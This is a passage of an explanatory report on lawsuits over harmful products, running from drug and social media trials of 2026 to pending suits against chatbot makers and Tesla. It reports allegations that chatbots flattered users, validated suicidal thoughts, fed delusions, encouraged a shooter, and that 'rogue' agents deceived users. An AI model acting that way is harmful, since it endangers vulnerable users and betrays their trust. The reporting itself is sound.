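| Vioxx | Strong in general, hard to prove for one person | Withdrew it, then settled | Jurors, if a judge admits the experts |
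| Opioids | Strong | Settled | Depends on the state |

The DTP vaccine does not fit this pattern well. The evidence against it was stronger than the evidence against Bendectin, yet Congress protected its makers and created nothing comparable for makers of morning-sickness pills. The difference was that the country could not do without the vaccine and had only one manufacturer left.

Opioids are the clearest exception. Despite overwhelming evidence of harm, state supreme courts rejected the legal theory that governments had relied on, because it would have let a single judge or jury set policy for an industry. AI plaintiffs who seek damages for harm to society at large would face the same objection, even with strong evidence.

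Verdicts also did not determine settlements in any simple way. Merck settled after winning most of its trials, and Merrell Dow offered $120 million to settle even though the science was on its side. The number of pending claims seems to have mattered more than how angry any one jury was. Public alarm increases that number, whether or not the alarm is justified, because it persuades people with unexplained injuries that they know the cause. Good evidence matters later, when judges and appeals courts decide whether the claims survive.

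### What AI cases would lack

Federal regulators had approved all four products before the lawsuits began. No federal law requires a company to prove that a chatbot is safe before releasing it, which changes the litigation for both plaintiffs and defendants.

Plaintiffs suing AI companies have an advantage because approval gives drug companies legal protection that AI companies don't have. Pellam, the maker of the chatbot in Ana Ruiz's hypothetical case, could not invoke a rule like New Jersey's limit on punitive damages for approved drugs, or tell jurors that federal scientists had examined its product and judged that its benefits outweighed its risks.

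Plaintiffs lose because nobody has had to collect the evidence they need. Merck's own trial, which had a comparison group, showed that Vioxx was dangerous. A parent who blames a chatbot for a teenager's depression would need studies comparing similar teenagers who did and didn't use it. Without such studies, a judge applying *Daubert* could exclude the parent's expert. Ruiz has a stronger case because doctors already know which combinations of medicines damage the kidneys, but she would still have to show that she took the medicines because of the chatbot's answer.

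The lack of data would also make a false alarm about AI harder to correct. By 1980 the FDA's advisers had 13 studies of Bendectin to weigh against the newspaper stories. A company accused of selling a harmful chatbot would have to rely mostly on its own tests, which jurors who distrust AI companies may not believe.

A compensation fund for AI injuries might appeal to lawmakers who want to limit the industry's liability, but it would be much harder to justify than the one for vaccines. The Supreme Court pointed out in Hannah Bruesewitz's case that the FDA has more than 90 regulations on how drugs are made, that vaccine makers must report side effects and that the agency can revoke a license. Those controls partly replaced lawsuits as a way to keep vaccines safe. Without similar controls, an AI fund would pay victims while removing much of the pressure on companies to fix their products. It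 would also need something like the Vaccine Injury Table, and nobody can yet list the injuries a chatbot causes or say how soon they should appear.

Lawsuits probably won't drive the largest AI companies out of business as they drove out vaccine makers, because these companies have far more money to cover their losses. Smaller developers are at greater risk. A firm whose only product is a medical chatbot with $13 million in annual sales could face the same $10 million insurance bill that Merrell Dow did, and might withdraw the chatbot even if it were useful and nobody had shown it to be dangerous.

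## What did juries do in the social media trials?

Jurors found against social media companies in three trials in 2026, and the companies settled three more cases at or just before trial. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was a defendant in all six. These cases are the closest precedent for suits against AI companies. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, also build leading AI models. Social media apps and chatbots, unlike drugs, reach the public without a regulator's approval.

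| Case | Claim | Who decided, in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Addictive design harmed one young woman | Jury, March | $6 million |
| New Mexico v. Meta, child safety | Meta misled the public about children's safety and created a public nuisance | Jury, March; judge, August | $375 million, then $567 million and safety measures |
| Breathitt County schools, Kentucky, v. four companies | Addictive apps cost the schools money | Settled in May | About $27 million |
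| States v. Meta, Oakland | Meta hid harm to minors | Settled during trial, August | Up to $17.1 billion and product changes |
| New Mexico v. Meta, privacy | Meta misled the public about privacy and content moderation | Jury, September; judge, October | $25 billion |
| K.D.B. and S.J. v. Meta, Snap and others, Los Angeles | Addictive design harmed two teenagers | Settled by November 2, during jury selection | No verdict |

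### Suing over the design instead of the posts

For decades Section 230 kept most cases like these away from juries. A girl who developed an eating disorder after seeing thousands of photos of thin women could not sue Instagram over the photos, because other users had posted them. So the plaintiffs' lawyers sued over features the companies had built themselves. In the first Los Angeles trial, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), they attacked infinite scroll (a feed that never ends), autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters, and compared the combination to a "digital casino".

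A company could change any of these features without removing posts, so the lawyers could treat the features as the company's own conduct and bring ordinary design-defect or negligence claims over them.

The weakness of this theory is that the features hold a teenager's attention because of what other people post, so a company can argue that the real complaint is about the posts. Beauty filters are the easiest case for plaintiffs, since the company's own software alters the face. Like counts are harder, because other users supply the likes and the company only displays the total. The defendants objected many times during the five-week trial that the questions were straying into content, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

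People who sue over what a chatbot itself wrote may not need this theory.

### Kaley's case

The plaintiff in the first trial was a 20-year-old from Chico, California, whom the court identified as K.G.M. and her lawyers called Kaley. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, two years below Instagram's minimum age. She testified that she ran to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had, and that she withdrew from friends and family. She developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing fixation on supposed flaws in one's appearance. She also sued TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, but both settled before the trial.

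Her lawyers showed the jury Meta's internal documents. One said that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to rival apps. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that the company had always made young users' safety a priority and asked why people would keep using a product that made them feel bad. Kaley's lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, finished questioning Zuckerberg by having colleagues hold up a 35-foot collage of selfies she had posted, many altered with beauty filters.

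The defense pointed to medical records that described emotional and physical abuse at home. Kaley's therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. The companies also argued that no scientific proof links social media to mental illness.

According to Michigan Public, the jurors had to decide whether Kaley's compulsive use of social media was a "substantial factor" in her problems and whether the defective design directly caused her distress. The judge did not ask them whether Meta and Google had created those problems. ABC News describes the finding as negligence. Either way, jurors could believe her home life had damaged her and still find the companies liable.

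On March 25 the jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70 percent of the total, or $4.2 million, to Meta and the remaining $1.8 million to YouTube.

Both companies asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7, and Google said YouTube would appeal too.

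Six million dollars is trivial for either company, but Kaley's case mattered greatly to both sides because it was a bellwether trial for about 2,000 other suits by parents and school districts. If each were worth as much as hers, the total would be $12 billion. That is a crude estimate, since some plaintiffs would lose and school districts claim different losses.

### How New Mexico got to $25 billion

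New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta twice, and both times argued that the company had deceived the public. That made his task easier than Lanier's. A misleading statement can itself violate the state's Unfair Practices Act, so the state did not have to trace any one child's depression to Instagram.

In the first case, jurors found on March 24, a day before Kaley's verdict, that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. They set civil penalties of $375 million. The Act allows up to $5,000 per violation, so if they applied that limit, they counted at least 75,000 violations.

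In the second case, the jurors counted far more violations. The case concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data from about 87 million Facebook profiles through a personality quiz and used it to target ads in the 2016 election. The state also accused Facebook of misleading people about how it handled misinformation and violent content. Jurors considered 34 separate instances, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). State lawyers argued that Facebook had deceived everybody in New Mexico, including people who had never used it. The jurors agreed, and on some counts they found 2.1 million violations, about one for each resident.

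The violations totaled 43,899,720, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). Judge Francis Mathew, not the jury, then set the amount.

| | Total | Per violation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum | $219 billion | $5,000 |
| What the state asked for | $35–40 billion | about $800–910 |
| What the judge ordered | $25 billion | about $570 |
| The most Meta said it should pay | $3.4 billion | about $77 |

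The total penalty depended far more on how jurors counted violations than on the amount per violation. If they had counted each of the 34 instances once, the maximum penalty would have been $170,000. To reach 43.9 million violations, they only had to accept that a public statement deceives the whole public, which they could do without being furious with Meta.

Judge Mathew wrote that Meta's communications were part of "a coherent strategy designed to mislead the public" (quoted by Picchi in *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion to New Mexico for misleading consumers*). The judgment grows by 15 percent a year until Meta pays, which would add $3.75 billion in the first year. Under the state constitution, the money goes to education. Torrez said it might have paid for a century of school construction, but conceded that an appeal would delay the money.

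New Mexico's lawyers had told the judge that Meta would change only if the penalty was large enough to move its share price. Meta's shares were up 2 percent after the announcement. Investors may have been thinking about the quarterly results due that afternoon, or may have expected that Meta would never pay the full sum.

### The cases that companies paid to end

After the two losses in March, the companies avoided several more verdicts by settling. The first trial over a school district's costs was due to start in federal court in Oakland on June 12. Breathitt County, a small district in the Kentucky mountains, wanted more than $60 million for mental health programs and lessons about the dangers of social media. Its superintendent estimated under oath that social media took up about a fifth of his working time.

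Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026) reports the settlement terms, obtained under Kentucky's open records laws. Meta agreed to pay $9 million, Snap and TikTok $8 million each, and YouTube slightly more than $2 million. YouTube also agreed to train teachers to use its videos in class, which could equally be considered marketing. Together, the payments exceeded the school district's annual budget of $25 million.

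The companies had picked Breathitt to go first, presumably because they liked their chances against it, but they still paid almost half of what it wanted rather than face a jury. More than 1,300 other districts have similar suits. Settling all of those for the same amount would cost about $35 billion, and many of the districts are much larger than Breathitt. Bloomberg Intelligence puts the upper limit on the companies' costs from the whole litigation, including suits by individuals and states, at $400 billion.

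On August 26 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with the states. It had been on trial in Oakland since the middle of the month over whether it hid or downplayed harm to minors. *Meta settles federal trial over claims Facebook, Instagram addict children* (Sorace, 2026) attributes the claims to 29 states, while *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (News From The States, 2026) lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories as recipients, so some states probably joined the deal without having taken part in the trial. Kentucky alone had told the judge that it was seeking $40 billion in civil penalties.

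The deal also released Meta from future liability over Cambridge Analytica. ABC News reports that 48 states took part in the deal, which it values at $18 billion, and that New Mexico and Florida did not. New Mexico went to trial alone and won a judgment larger than the payments to all the participating states combined. Those states will get their money sooner and with much less risk.

The second Los Angeles trial ended early, without a verdict, because all the defendants settled. The plaintiffs were an 18-year-old from Mississippi and a 16-year-old girl, identified in court as K.D.B. and S.J. They blamed features such as endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, Snapchat's count of consecutive days two friends have exchanged messages, for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. TikTok and YouTube settled first, Meta settled during jury selection, and Snap, the last defendant, settled on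 November 2, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). *Snap settles social media addiction lawsuit to avoid trial* (Bell, 2026) notes that Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, had been due to testify. Having seen Zuckerberg testify, Snap may have wanted to keep Spiegel off the stand.

### Documents or dislike?

Many potential jurors admit to bias against big corporations, so the verdicts could reflect views they already held. Or they could reflect the evidence, especially what Meta's own staff had written.

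The numbers that jurors chose are a better clue to whether they acted mainly on a dislike of big technology companies than a verdict form or a juror's later account, neither of which is reliable on this point. Kaley's jurors set punitive damages equal to her compensation, which is within even the strictest limit that *State Farm* suggested. The first Vioxx jury had shown no such restraint. Kaley's jurors also distinguished between the companies, putting more than twice as much blame on Meta as on YouTube. People acting mainly on dislike would probably have been less careful.

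The second New Mexico jury fits the theory of hostile jurors better. It accepted the state's broadest claim, that Facebook had deceived even people who never used it. But the jurors were choosing among legal theories the judge had allowed, and the judge set the penalty.

The plaintiffs' ages help explain the difference from tobacco, since jurors saw damaging company documents in both cases. Rose Cipollone's jurors still put most of the fault on her, but she was an adult. Kaley was six when she first used YouTube, and a company can hardly argue that a six-year-old knew the risks. Meta's documents about "tweens" also suggested that it wanted users too young to sign up under its own rules.

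The documents and the plaintiff's age probably influenced the jurors most, and distrust probably made them readier to read the documents in the worst light. If so, jurors would probably be less receptive to an adult who sues an AI company. Ana Ruiz, the chatbot user in the hypothetical case, is much more like Cipollone than Kaley.

Three verdicts are also too few to establish a pattern. Merck lost the first Vioxx trial and then won most of the others. The social media companies might have won some of the cases they settled, and settling shows only that they preferred not to risk a trial.

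### Does social media cause the harm?

Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does and which parts of it are to blame. Sonia Livingstone, who leads a research center on children and digital technology at the London School of Economics, told the Associated Press that it is unclear which features do the most damage. She said there was ample evidence that vulnerable children are more susceptible to the companies' design features. But the evidence for any single feature will look weaker when researchers test it alone, because the features matter in combination. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, is more confident. She said that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations have played a very important role in problematic use and, through it, in adolescents' mental health problems. Both researchers' views appear in *A New Mexico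 judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026).

Meta responds that teen mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can link it to a single app. This is partly fair. Unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones, so a study that finds heavy users more depressed does not show which came first. A trial with a comparison group, like the one that exposed the danger of Vioxx, would help, but nobody can assign one group of children to ten years of Instagram and another to none.

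The courts avoided this uncertainty in two ways. Kaley's jurors judged one person's history, and a "substantial factor" need not be the main one, so a verdict for her is compatible with social media doing little harm to most children. The New Mexico cases depended even less on the science, because the state was suing over what Meta had told the public. In the privacy case, the jury found Meta liable. Meta's lawyer Matt Nicholson objected that the jury had not found that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed by them.

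Deception claims could therefore matter a great deal for AI, where studies of harm are even scarcer. AI companies often publish statements about how safe their models are. An attorney general who can show that one of these statements was misleading would not have to prove that a chatbot had made anyone ill. The threat of such lawsuits could also lead companies to make only vague safety claims, or to make none at all.

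### What the companies have to change

None of the juries ordered Meta to change its products. The changes came from a judge and from a settlement.

After the $375 million verdict, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the second phase of the New Mexico child safety trial without the jury. On August 6 he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. He likened the platforms to factories and described the psychological harm to children as their pollution. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, most of it for treatment services for young people, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

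The judge also ordered safety measures that run for five years (Sinkewicz, 2026, *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*). Users under 18 are limited to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Meta must display warnings, hide like counts on minors' accounts unless a parent decides otherwise, stop recommending children's accounts to adults, and block messages to minors from adults who are not their friends or followers. The order also restricts AI chatbots, so a suit about social media has already produced a court-ordered limit on AI.

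The measures apply only to children in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline for introducing them. Meta would have to work out which users live there, probably from internet addresses, and which are minors. Federal privacy law makes it harder to identify minors, because the court cannot order Meta to make young children provide personal data to prove their age.

The judge did not restrict infinite scroll, autoplay or algorithmic recommendations, although lawyers had built the addiction cases around such features. He reasoned that other platforms use them too, and that restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. Livingstone's point about combinations makes this omission more serious, because removing one feature at a time may leave most of the effect in place.

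The August settlement deals with the competition problem differently. Meta agreed to daily time limits, a night mode, parental controls and limits on likes for teenagers, but the deal ties these reforms to similar action by TikTok and YouTube, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. This protects Meta from losing teenagers to rivals, but it also gives TikTok and YouTube, which are outside the deal, some influence over how much of it takes effect. An AI company asked to make its chatbot less engaging would have the same reason to insist on a similar condition.

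### What appeals could undo

Each judgment has a different legal weakness. Kaley's judgment depends on the distinction between a platform's design and its users' posts. If a higher court decides that nobody can separate an endless feed from what is in it, Section 230 could defeat her claim and most of the personal injury suits behind it. If the court rules only that her jurors heard too much about content, there would be a new trial, but plaintiffs could still use the legal theory. Meta had not yet set out its arguments when it filed its notice in July.

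The $567 million and the safety measures in New Mexico rest on public nuisance, a theory that the high courts of Oklahoma and Ohio rejected in opioid cases. New Mexico's courts don't have to follow those rulings. Oklahoma's court reasoned that a drugmaker loses control of its pills once it sells them. That applies poorly to Meta, which controls its apps while children use them, and it would apply poorly to a chatbot that runs on its maker's computers. If Meta won on nuisance, it would escape the safety measures but probably still owe the $375 million, which rests on the consumer protection law.

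The $25 billion judgment is the most vulnerable to being reduced. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that legal experts see a strong basis for reducing it. Meta argues that the size of the penalty violates due process and that the state's law does not protect people who weren't on Facebook. If a court accepts the second argument, it could throw out a large share of the violations without ruling on whether the penalty is excessive. The limits in *State Farm* are hard to apply here because they compare punitive damages with compensation, and New Mexico won no compensation in this case. But even $3.4 billion, the most Meta said it should pay, would be nine times the penalty in the child safety case.

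Appeals can't easily undo the settlements. Like the opioid companies, Meta would have to honor its deal with the states even if it got Kaley's verdict overturned. But a reversal would change how much it costs to settle the remaining cases. The next school trial, which the plaintiffs chose, involves a district in Tucson, Arizona, and is due in February 2027.

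## How far have lawsuits against AI companies got?

Lawsuits over chatbots are roughly where the social media lawsuits were before their first trials. Injured users and bereaved families have filed dozens, and judges have let a few proceed. No jury had decided a chatbot injury case by early December 2026, as far as public reports show. The closest verdict came in a case about Tesla's driving software.

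| Case | Court | What the plaintiffs allege | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Federal, Florida | A chatbot led a 14-year-old to suicide | Most claims survived in 2025; settled in January 2026 |
| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, including Raine v. OpenAI | State, San Francisco | ChatGPT's design caused suicides, delusions and a killing | Pending before one court since February 2026 |
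| Estate of Soelberg v. OpenAI | Federal, San Francisco | ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself | Judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause it |
| Florida State University shooting | Federal, Florida | ChatGPT encouraged the gunman | OpenAI asked for dismissal in September 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting (41 suits) | Federal, San Francisco | OpenAI saw the danger and did not warn police | OpenAI asked for dismissal in November 2026 |
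| Florida and eight other states v. OpenAI | Nine state courts | OpenAI made false claims about safety | Filed in June and October 2026 |
| Benavides v. Tesla | Federal, Florida | Autopilot contributed to a fatal crash | $243 million verdict in 2025; trial judge upheld it |

By early September, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over psychological harm, injury or death, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*. At least nine more followed by mid-November, so the total is about 60 if none has ended. That total excludes the nine state suits. Reports from the autumn give no trial date for any of them.

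### The first ruling ended in a settlement

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google that October. On May 21, 2025, a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, including the claims for wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The judge dismissed a claim that the defendants had inflicted emotional distress on purpose.

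Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several similar ones on undisclosed terms, so the ruling never led to a trial. In making it, the judge assumed that everything Garcia alleged was true. Other judges can follow the ruling's reasoning but don't have to.

### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI in August 2025. Their son Adam, for whom a California AI law is now named, had died by suicide in April at 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Edelson PC (2026), the family's law firm, alleges that GPT-4o, the model he used, made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI's defense, similar to the one tobacco companies used against adults, was that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT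 had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raines' suit with 11 others as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). Under this arrangement, a single judge manages the preparation of all the cases, so OpenAI hands over its documents once and faces one set of rulings on the common legal questions. OpenAI supported the grouping, while the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). The Raines had sued first and may not have wanted to wait for the others. The order paused all 12 cases until the state assigned a trial judge.

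The lawyers who asked for coordination blame specific design choices in ChatGPT: its stored memory of intimate details, its humanlike manner, its tendency to flatter and agree with users, its attempts to prolong conversations and its constant availability. This follows the social media plaintiffs' strategy of attacking features instead of content, and some of the same lawyers are involved. The petition lists a lawyer from the Lanier Law Firm, whose founder won Kaley's case.

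Most of the original plaintiffs are less like Kaley than that suggests. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), only two of the first eight cases involve minors, Adam Raine and a 17-year-old.

In October Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits that it expects to be added to those before the San Francisco court. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His lawyers emphasize that police found no family or emotional cause, a finding that would deny OpenAI the defense Meta tried against Kaley.

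The claims have also spread beyond mental health. In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. This is the pending suit most like Ana Ruiz's hypothetical case.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI's safety system had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June for conversations about gun violence. The company closed the account but did not tell the police, and she opened another.

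The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account thought she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying police (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized to the town for not alerting police.

Families filed seven suits in April, and survivors and witnesses filed 30 more around the start of September. David Eby, the province's premier, blamed the new suits on OpenAI leaving mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The provincial government and the school district have also sued, bringing the total to 41.

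OpenAI first asked the court to send the Tumbler Ridge shooting cases to Canada. It argued that the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials with important evidence are there, beyond the reach of a California court's subpoenas, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California, and warned that British Columbia's wrongful-death rules could limit some families to recovering little more than funeral costs. Moving the cases would also take them away from American jurors.

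On December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's conversations secret and ordered that they be released on December 8, apart from advice on weapons and explosives. OpenAI had not given specific reasons that outweighed the public's right of access, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge also noted that the press had already published many of the messages. The public will therefore see important evidence before she decides whether the cases can proceed and before jury selection.

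### Nine states sue

Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints contain long identical passages. Nine state courts will consider many of the same claims and could rule differently on them.

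The October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely telling the public, especially parents, that its products were safe. Their examples include encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice and an app rating that described ChatGPT as suitable for children of 12 or 13. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. New Mexico's jury verdicts against Meta rested on similar deception claims, which do not require proof that a product made anyone ill.

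### Is a chatbot a product?

If the law treats ChatGPT as a service, plaintiffs lose their design-defect claims and have to show that OpenAI was careless. The judge in Garcia's case treated Character.AI as a product because the allegations concerned specific design features. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says that OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service" in the San Francisco cases, and that a ruling in OpenAI's favor on this point would be decisive. That is probably an overstatement, since the Raines and many other plaintiffs also sue for negligence, which covers services.

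Plaintiffs who clear that hurdle must still identify a defect. In many states they have to describe a safer design that the company could have used. This is hard to do for a language model, because its engineers often can't trace a particular answer to a particular choice they made. Plaintiffs can instead point to the model's broader behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them too much. The withdrawal is decent evidence that the company could make a less flattering version, but it doesn't prove that such a version would have saved anyone.

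### Is its output protected speech?

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive what its chatbots write. The judge in Garcia's case agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the output was speech. The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025) reports that the company lost the point "at least for now". The case settled before the judge could return to the question.

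OpenAI raised the defense again in its November motion in the Tumbler Ridge cases, arguing that conversations with chatbots deserve the same protection as books and video games. Older cases give it some support. In 1988 a California appeals court held that the First Amendment barred parents from suing over an Ozzy Osbourne record their son had listened to before he killed himself. But a chatbot, unlike a record, responds to one person, whose messages may show that they are in crisis.

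Plaintiffs can also cite a 1997 ruling in which a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that case, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession, so the precedent is weaker against it.

If judges accept OpenAI's argument, claims about what ChatGPT wrote would be very hard to win. Claims about age checks, or about letting a banned user open a second account, might survive because they don't depend on ChatGPT's output.

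There are more predictions than rulings on whether Section 230 protects AI companies. Character Technologies did not rely on it in its motion to dismiss Garcia's suit, so that decision left the question open. According to National Law Review, the defense is very unlikely to succeed for AI companies.

### Who caused a suicide or a shooting?

Causation is likely to be the hardest question for plaintiffs. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the dead person's own decision, which broke the causal link to anyone else's earlier wrong. They have made exceptions, such as when the defendant had custody of the person. Four of the first eight ChatGPT suits try another way around the rule, by alleging that OpenAI broke a California criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. But it is hard to prove that a company acted deliberately when its software wrote the messages.

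Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate says ChatGPT had reinforced his belief that she was spying on him. The two estates sued separately, and OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause the son's case because the mother's was already under way in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that what caused her death was "not necessarily coextensive" with what caused his. Her estate probably has the easier case before a jury, since jurors can't blame her for using the chatbot.

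When someone shoots strangers, victims who sue an AI company usually have to show that it owed them a duty. American law rarely requires anyone to stop another person's crime. One exception is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California decision requiring psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school in Tumbler Ridge, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but a judge could still extend the reasoning in *Tarasoff* to a company whose staff had read a user's messages and recognized the danger.

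Even if OpenAI had a duty to warn the police, the families would have to show that a warning would probably have prevented the shooting eight months later. The police would have had to follow up, find grounds to act, and intervene in a way that still had an effect in February. If each step had a 75 percent chance of happening given the one before, the chance of all three would be 42 percent, too low to meet the civil standard of "more likely than not". Jurors don't multiply probabilities like this, and the true figures could be higher. But OpenAI's interest in Canadian police and mental-health witnesses suggests that it will dispute each step.

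The families also allege that ChatGPT helped the shooter, a claim that would not depend on what the police might have done. Judge Corley called the chatbot's responses to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems "a central issue in these cases".

The suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is weaker on this point. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept that defense in this case but reject it in the Tumbler Ridge case, companies that review alarming conversations will face more liability than companies that don't, unless judges also treat failing to review them as careless.

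### The nearest verdict: a Tesla on Autopilot

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the company's Autopilot driver-assistance software switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

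Her family and Angulo argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the car's automatic speed control. On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, leaving Tesla to challenge the verdict in the federal appeals court.

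Jurors assigned most of the blame for a death to the user of an automated system and still punished its maker heavily. That is encouraging for plaintiffs suing over someone else's use of AI, such as the Adams estate. It is less encouraging for Ruiz. If jurors assigned her 67 percent of the fault, she would recover nothing for negligence in Florida and only a third of her loss in California.

The comparison with Autopilot fails in other ways too. A car is clearly a product and steering is not speech, whereas a chatbot company can argue that its chatbot is not a product and that its output is speech. Data from the car showed what Autopilot did in the seconds before the crash. A chatbot usually harms people through decisions that they or others make, sometimes over months, and even a complete transcript can't show what they would have done without it.

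### What these suits can't reach

A tort suit requires a plaintiff who has already suffered a loss. The Constitution imposes a similar rule in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that people who face only a risk of future harm can't sue for damages over it. Suppose Pellam, the company that made Ruiz's chatbot, finds that its newest model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and releases it anyway. No one has a claim for damages until somebody uses the model that way, however reckless the release was.

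Near misses have the same problem. In a suit against Google, Joel Gavalas alleges that its Gemini chatbot drew his son Jonathan into a delusional world and led him to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami International Airport. A court will hear about the attempt only because Jonathan later killed himself, which gave his father a wrongful death claim. If Jonathan had recovered, the people at the airport could hardly have sued over an attack that never reached them, and most would never have heard of it.

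Concealed incidents rarely reach a jury because the victims don't know whom to sue. Discovery starts only after someone files a complaint with enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss. Soon after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had debated whether to warn the police. Without that report, the families might have known only that the shooter had used ChatGPT, as millions of people do.

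Lawsuits can also fail when harm is too hard to trace or too large. If an AI-assisted cyberattack takes down a hospital, the attackers may have used several models and deleted their records, so no victim can show which company's model mattered. A disaster that costs more than a developer is worth would leave most victims unpaid, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit where the danger is greatest.

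State attorneys general can go further than private plaintiffs because a misleading statement can be illegal before it hurts anyone. The October suits raise concerns about "rogue" AI agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users. They cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Iowa added a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Of all the claims in these cases, Iowa's count comes closest to enforcing safety against a dangerous capability itself, but no reported ruling has yet tested it.

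These suits still depend on information that has come out. The states have relied on OpenAI's admissions and on whistleblowers. An attorney general has much less to base a suit on when a company keeps an incident secret and makes no safety claims.

### What hostility changes

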